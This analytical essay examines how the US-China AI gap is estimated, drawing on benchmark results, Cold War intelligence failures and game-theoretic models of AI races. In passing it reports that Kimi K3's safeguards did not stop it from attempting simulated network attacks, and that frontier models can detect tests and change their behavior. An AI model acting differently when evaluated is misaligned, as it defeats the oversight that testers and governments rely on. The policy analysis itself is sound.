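Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent is the hardest to interpret. It uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best models score around 1,500, so the gap is about 40 points. A lead of that size means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small difference, but the percentage gap means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave people's preferences the same and shrink the gap to 1.6 percent. The ratings also depend on which answers people like, and many users cannot tell which of two plausible answers to a hard question is right.

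Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. The estimate was vague, but it fit the evidence better than any of the exact figures.

### Kimi K3 and the end of the American lead

Two Chinese models that summer made the gap look much smaller. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released the first, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level overall with the six-month-old GPT-5.2 and level on cyber tasks with the four-month-old Opus 4.6.

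Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It beat every American model at designing web pages in Arena's tests and cost 40 percent less to use than Opus 4.8. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*, was typical of the reaction. Axios noted that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Chow reported that America's lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

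A week after the release, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, K3 tried to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two strongest models. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

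These results are consistent with the ones in the headlines, because designing a web page and attacking a network are different skills. The testers called their results preliminary and did not convert them into a gap in months. They also turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so an ordinary customer would have found a smaller difference. K3 was still the strongest open-weight model they had tested on cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

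The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explained much of the disagreement by the choice of tests. Moonshot had published results for its model K3 on 35 tests, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But the list had no cyber tests and little serious mathematics. On a hard mathematics test run by Epoch AI, K3 scored below a seven-month-old American model. K3 was about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to coding and agent tasks. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's broader index.

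The article also distinguishes two ways to measure the gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, while the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. They are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. On Epoch's scale, the trend suggested that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected organizations in April 2026, by March 2027. That forward-looking gap of 11 months is about twice the backward-looking one. The forward-looking estimate is less reliable because it is a projection and because the blogger had to estimate Mythos's score from Anthropic's own, slightly different index.

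Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### Where the nine-month figure came from

The published estimates soon moved the other way again. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October it was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). If such a figure is based on the share of tasks solved, it can fall even when the difference in ability stays the same. For example, if two models stay 460 points apart on CAISI's scale, the gap in the share of tasks solved falls from 43 percentage points to 9 as the weaker model improves from solving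 half of a test to solving 90 percent of it.

China Daily, a state newspaper, also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months and said that before DeepSeek's breakthrough it had been two to three years.

On 27 November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a much larger figure of up to nine months, which appears to come from DeepSeek. The newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which draws heavily on The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, reports that DeepSeek researchers discussed the gap among themselves in October. They thought China was about three to six months behind, and estimated that the gap could widen to nine months if American companies completely prevented distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one).

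Nine months was therefore a conditional forecast, not a measurement. The condition is easily omitted, as in Parekh's own caption to an illustration, which describes a lead that "stretches from 3–6 months to 9". The November headline also mentioned export controls, but the researchers made their estimate before the Commerce Department announced a new chip rule on 16 November. That rule requires licenses for data centers in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, that provide advanced American chips to Chinese users. If it works, the gap could grow to more than nine months.

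The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Z.ai had already missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it lost all its foreign computing power. If Moonshot were China's only leading developer and each of its models arrived four months behind, the gap just before its next release would be ten months on the present schedule and 16 on the slower one. The real effect would be smaller because other Chinese companies release models in between. Z.ai, for example, released a smaller improved model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

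The more careful estimates from 2026 differ less than those in the headlines. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 implies a gap of about six months, the Epoch-based estimate for K3 was about five, and DeepSeek's researchers said three to six. The DeepSeek estimate is especially useful because the researchers were talking among themselves and had little reason to flatter their company. All three estimates date from before the new chip rule could have had much effect.

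### Who used the estimates, and for what

People have used both small and large gaps to argue for export controls. In July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were quickly catching up through unauthorized distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Feith credited the controls with helping to widen the gap in chips and presented this as a reason for confidence in the American position. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, called the controls misguided. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than pushing China to make its own. The size of the gap cannot settle this dispute, which depends on how large the gap would have been without the controls.

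The Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls, also runs CAISI, and it has an interest in results that make American products look better. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek tests in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and warned against relying on foreign AI. CAISI's findings were more moderate and included a rise of nearly 1,000 percent in downloads of DeepSeek models since January. So far, CAISI's methods give little reason to think that the department's interest has biased its scores. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

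Companies used the fear of falling behind China to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the administration's AI plan, and cited Chinese competition as a reason to build data centers faster and loosen copyright rules. But a small gap can also be an argument against spending. After K3 appeared, Axios questioned whether American companies could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers if a cheaper Chinese model was nearly as good.

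Opponents of regulation also used the race with China to argue their case. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". After DeepSeek released R1, Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had cancelled the order on the day of the release, so R1 is very unlikely to have been the reason.

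A small gap also helps Chinese companies win customers abroad, as Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence pointed out when the figure fell to 3 percent.

By late 2026 people were also using the gap between American and Chinese models to argue about whether American companies could safely slow down. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the answer depends on what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, rather than on the present gap. That in turn depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes.

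Suppose China is six months behind and American companies pause for three months. If none of China's progress depends on new American models, the gap shrinks to three months. If half of it does, China makes only a month and a half of progress during the pause, leaving a gap of four and a half months. The gap might shrink faster, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for a while. Stopping distillation before a pause would help preserve the lead, so tilmanr and Schaeffer think it deserves particular attention.

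## What carries over from weapons to AI

An analyst judging a rival's AI program has to estimate its chips, electricity, data centers, released and unreleased models, algorithms and intentions. Each has a rough precedent in earlier weapons programs. The precedents point to different errors, so a government could not correct its AI estimates by always raising them or always lowering them.

| What to estimate | What outsiders can observe | Closest precedent | Likelier error |
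|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Imports, factory orders, chips they take apart | Soviet uranium in the 1940s | Underestimate |
| Electricity and data centers | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | Soviet factories in the 1950s | Overestimate |
| Released models | Almost everything, if the model is open-weight | Soviet missile tests | Slight overestimate |
| Unreleased models | Leaks and hints from staff | Soviet biological laboratories | Underestimate |
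| Algorithms | Papers, and the models that use them | The first Soviet atomic bomb | Underestimate |
| Intentions | Speeches, plans, spending | The bomber and missile gaps | Overestimate |

### Chips, electricity and algorithms

In the 1940s, American analysts were so sure the Soviets lacked uranium that they took evidence of large reactors as a sign that the Soviet program was in trouble. An analyst who trusts export controls could make the same mistake with chips. An estimate of what Chinese factories produce leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and old stockpiles. Stockpiles alone may explain much of the difference between the two estimates of Huawei's output in 2025.

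Data centers are large and hard to hide, and their power supply limits how many chips they can run. Zhou Li's Chinese-language essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) describes a 75-megawatt site in Finland that can hold 60,000 AI chips, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site could run up to 400,000 chips. But the site might be half empty or full of older chips. It is also dual-use, since the same machines could be training a frontier model or recommending videos.

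National electricity figures are even weaker evidence. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) cites a forecast that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. That shows what China could power, much as Soviet factory space showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could have built, but not how much of the power will go to AI.

Algorithms are harder to track because a better training method needs no new building and fits in a file. General Groves expected the Soviets to need up to 20 years to build a bomb because he assumed they would have to repeat everything the Americans had done. An American who assumes that China must use as much computing power as OpenAI did would be mirror-imaging in the same way. Followers can also steal the leader's work. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin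 and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 role-playing games about an AI race, in which the theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events. The games show what players expect rather than what governments do, but Klaus Fuchs did pass American bomb secrets to the Soviets.

### Models that companies keep back

Testers can study an open-weight model far more closely than Cold War analysts could study a missile. For example, Zhou can report that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. The main danger is trusting tests the developer chose.

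Comparing public models can still misstate a lead. Figures such as CAISI's depend on release dates, and a company may finish a model months before releasing it. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one that came out *L* months earlier. If American developers wait *a* months before releasing a model and Chinese developers wait *c* months, the real gap between the dates when they reached that level is

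*L* + *a* − *c*.

If *L* is six months, *a* is four and *c* is one, the American lead is nine months. If both sides wait equally long, the public comparison is correct.

American companies probably hold back more of their best models than Chinese companies do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their flagship models. Public comparisons therefore probably understate the American lead. An American official who compared an unreleased American model with a public Chinese one would overstate the lead by assuming that Chinese companies have no unreleased models. Unreleased models also matter for future progress, because a company can use them to write code and run experiments for its next model.

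The comparison would become much less reliable if Chinese companies stopped publishing, because the measured gap would keep growing whatever was happening inside their laboratories. Z.ai's missed November deadline was probably a real delay, but for the first few months outsiders could not tell whether the company was late or keeping a model secret. A stronger model can run in the same data center as a public chatbot, which would hide it better than civilian cover hid Biopreparat.

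### What Chinese leaders and companies say they want

Chinese leaders talk mostly about using AI throughout the economy and keeping it under control. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan published in March 2026, five times as many as in the previous plan, and describes a goal of bringing AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030. VandeHei says the government's greatest fear about AI is that someone will turn it against the government. *Let AI Keep Improving the Well-Being of All Humanity* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, summarizes a July speech in Shanghai in which Xi Jinping called for open development, safeguards against AI's risks and better global governance.

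Some company leaders are more ambitious. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, gave a speech in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" (Perlo, 2025, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu (now Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence, although Wu's speech is an exception.

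In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that rapidly self-improving AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the article did not call for slowing down and may not reflect a change of policy.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

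Their conclusion seems right about the government and less certain about the companies. Public statements are weak evidence in either direction, since Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have and denied having biological weapons that they did have. The published model weights are better evidence, because a government trying to monopolize superintelligence would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models.

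But such a judgment can go out of date quickly. In 1969 the CIA thought the Soviet military was skeptical of biological weapons, which may have been roughly true. Within about two years, ambitious scientists had persuaded the leadership to expand the program. Chinese AI executives could likewise persuade leaders in Beijing to expand AI development.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

*Are you really in a race?* (2022), by Haydn Belfield, uses the experiences of the physicist Leo Szilard and of Daniel Ellsberg to warn AI researchers against wrongly believing they are in a race. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to develop a bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first, but Germany had no serious bomb program. Ellsberg had written an essay against nuclear weapons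 as a schoolboy, but at RAND he worked 70-hour weeks on the threat of a Soviet missile attack, when the Soviet Union in fact had four missiles. He did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

Belfield fears that AI researchers will make the same mistake about China. They might support a "sprint" on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 percent of American output in its peak year. In 2022 that would have been about $84 billion. If China was not sprinting, the project would mainly bring dangerous AI forward before anyone had made it safe. Belfield advises researchers to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before joining a sprint themselves, to be wary when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that governments cannot run such projects without researchers.

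The German case is stronger than the missile gap case. Fear of Germany helped start the Manhattan Project, while the missile gap scare enlarged a program that already existed. Belfield estimates that the scare brought American ICBMs forward by about five years, but the essay's own timeline lists a failed American test in June 1957, four months before Sputnik.

One reader objected that Belfield focused on two overestimates and mentioned the underestimate of the Soviet bomb only in passing. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not claim that mistaken races were the most common outcome. Another reader made the more serious objection that nobody knew in 1939 whether Germany would build a bomb, and that a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified the American project. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to begin.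 That concession is hard to reconcile with the advice to wait for high confidence, which nobody could have had about Germany in 1941.

How likely a rival sprint must be depends on how dangerous it is to race. Suppose that a sprinting rival would win 60 percent of the time if a government held back and 20 percent of the time if it raced. Suppose also that racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that harms everyone, and that this disaster would be *k* times as bad as the rival winning. If *p* is the probability that the rival is sprinting, racing is worthwhile when

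0.4*p* > 0.05*k*.

If the disaster is as bad as losing, *k* is 1 and racing makes sense when *p* is above 12.5 percent. If the disaster is four times as bad, *p* must be above 50 percent for racing to make sense. If it is more than eight times as bad, racing is never worthwhile, even against a rival who is certainly sprinting.

Building the atomic bomb carried little risk of a worldwide accident. Edward Teller worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but his colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely. Even a low probability of a German bomb was therefore enough to justify the American program. People who think that a race would greatly increase the risk of losing control of AI should demand much stronger evidence that China is rushing to build advanced AI before supporting one.

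The calculation treats *p* as fixed, but *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the rival's own sprint causes the disaster. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the winner gains so much. A government has the most reason to accept that reasoning if it is sure that its rival will take the risk anyway, a belief that was false about Germany.

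Belfield's argument is strongest for the period after governments learned that their estimates were wrong. Staying in a race at that point can be a mistake even if it was right to enter on thin evidence. Almost nobody left Los Alamos in 1944 when the Germans turned out to have no bomb program, and the United States kept adding missiles after 1961.

### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race in which better intelligence about rivals often makes the race more dangerous.

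In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

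Suppose that everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if

*s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition. If enmity is 1, a leader 0.8 ahead accepts a 20 percent chance of disaster, and one only 0.1 ahead accepts a 90 percent chance.

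If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are more careful. A disaster is then likely only if every team is weak, since otherwise a strong, more careful team wins. If teams do not know their own capability, they cannot tell whether taking risks would help, so they take fewer. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
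|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. Ignorance is safest in every row. But public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the last row, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill.

### Adding luck

In that model even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

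1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is now the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If a state's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, it wins about 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6, and over 99 percent when *m* is 30.

Public knowledge leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. When luck matters a lot, the first effect is stronger, and public knowledge is safer than private. When small leads decide the race, public knowledge can be more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues graph, this switch happens when *m* is about 6.

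The history supports including luck in models of an AI race. An American satellite launch failed in December 1957, and another succeeded about two months later. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could have known whether a small lead mattered. By 1942 the range was much narrower. Leads may therefore become more decisive as a project nears its end, and public knowledge that was useful early in an AI race could become dangerous later.

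Other assumptions fit the cases less well. In both models the teams may lack information, but they never believe anything false. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of a state that took risks because it thought it was behind, but the United States was ahead and had the wrong figures. The missile build-up was also a contest to make more of an existing weapon, which they distinguish from a race for a new technology.

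Correcting a false belief can have a larger effect than providing information where there was none. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity set to 1, a leading team that is 0.8 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. An accurate estimate would reduce that to 20 percent. If the team had instead overestimated its lead, an accurate estimate would make it less careful.

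Both models also imply that a state that discovers it has a large lead will take more care. The United States discovered such a lead in 1944 and again in 1961, but kept building both times. The states in these models want only to win safely against one rival, while American officials were also thinking about other enemies and Congress.

Finally, both models assume that the first success settles the contest. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but could not make Stalin accept its terms. AI could be different if the first very capable system improved itself so quickly that no one else could catch up.

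### If one country has stopped

Estimates would matter even more to a state that had stopped its own frontier development while another country carried on. Suppose the state has a lead of *G* months and needs *r* months to restart. If the other country makes *v* months of progress each month, the state can stay stopped for

*G* / *v* − *r*

months before it has to begin restarting. With a six-month lead, two months to restart and a rival moving at normal speed, that is four months.

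If the state overestimated its rival and thought its own lead was four months, it would restart after two and lose half the time it could have spent on safety research. If it underestimated the rival and thought its lead was eight months, it would wait six. By then the lead would be gone, and the state would fall two months behind before its own work resumed.

An overestimate could also end the halt. If the state resumed development, other countries that had stopped might restart too, and a rival that had not been racing might begin. The state would then probably conclude that its estimate had been right. An underestimate could leave the state dependent on a more powerful rival, or exposed to the kind of accident the halt was meant to prevent, in the rival's laboratory. The underestimate is probably worse if the rival is a capable developer close behind. If the rival mainly wants to use existing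 AI throughout its economy, an overestimate is more likely, and the state would give up the halt needlessly.

The state could reduce the harm from an underestimate without exaggerating the threat. If it kept its chips and staff ready to restart within two weeks, it could safely halt for five and a half months in the example, instead of four.

Stopping American AI progress would also make China's harder to measure. If a Chinese model then passed the best American one, no American model would have reached its level earlier, so CAISI could not express the gap as a number of months. Testers would need harder tests that did not require a stronger American model for comparison.

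### Remedies

A stated range is better than a single figure. "Three to nine months, with 80 percent confidence" gives an official more information than "eight months", and after enough such estimates someone can check whether about 80 percent of the ranges contained the true value. But a range does not correct a wrong assumption behind the estimate. The Army's 1957 ranges for Soviet bombers were still far too high. A range based only on public AI models could also miss a secret one.

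Recorded dissents would help when someone has a better answer, as the Army and Navy did in June 1961. AI estimators could publish the strongest disagreement next to the main figure, including how the result changes if cyber skills count for more than mathematics. Dissents don't help when everyone makes the same error, as the agencies did about Iraq's chemical weapons. They also don't help when readers never see them, as happened at RAND during the missile gap and with the public version of the Iraq estimate.

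Estimators could also write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. Belfield suggests that signs of a secret sprint could include leading researchers ceasing to publish, a jump in government spending, or large amounts of computing power going to an unexplained project. Suppose an analyst sees a 30 percent chance that China has such a project and thinks a search would have a 70 percent chance of detecting it. Finding nothing should lower the probability to about 11 percent. Writing this down beforehand would make it harder to explain away every failed search, as Groves's staff did with Germany. But the analyst would still miss a project that did not look as expected. Before 1991 Iraq enriched uranium by a method that nobody was looking for, and an AI project might use rented foreign chips or need far fewer chips than expected.

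Joint testing would give rival governments the same evidence. The British and American institutes already test models together. On 20 November 2026, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to jacquesthibs, China's account of their meeting gives little more detail. Joint tests would miss any model that a company did not hand over. They could also mislead, because frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behavior, as Rendall and colleagues note. And if the tests showed two hostile countries almost level near the end of a race, both might cut corners.

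The closest AI equivalent to counting missile silos is monitoring chips and data centers. Inspectors could compare the number of chips at a site with its power use and ask what the machines were doing. They would miss smuggled chips and undeclared sites, and chip counts alone would not show whether a site was training a new model or serving customers. Better algorithms are a larger problem. If a new method halved the computing power needed for a given model, a country could train a stronger one without adding chips. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so monitoring would probably work best in the next few years.

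Inspection would work only if governments were willing to believe a reassuring result. In 2003, American officials did not believe UN inspectors' reassuring reports from Iraq. Governments that agree to inspect each other's data centers could decide beforehand how far a clean report should lower their estimates.
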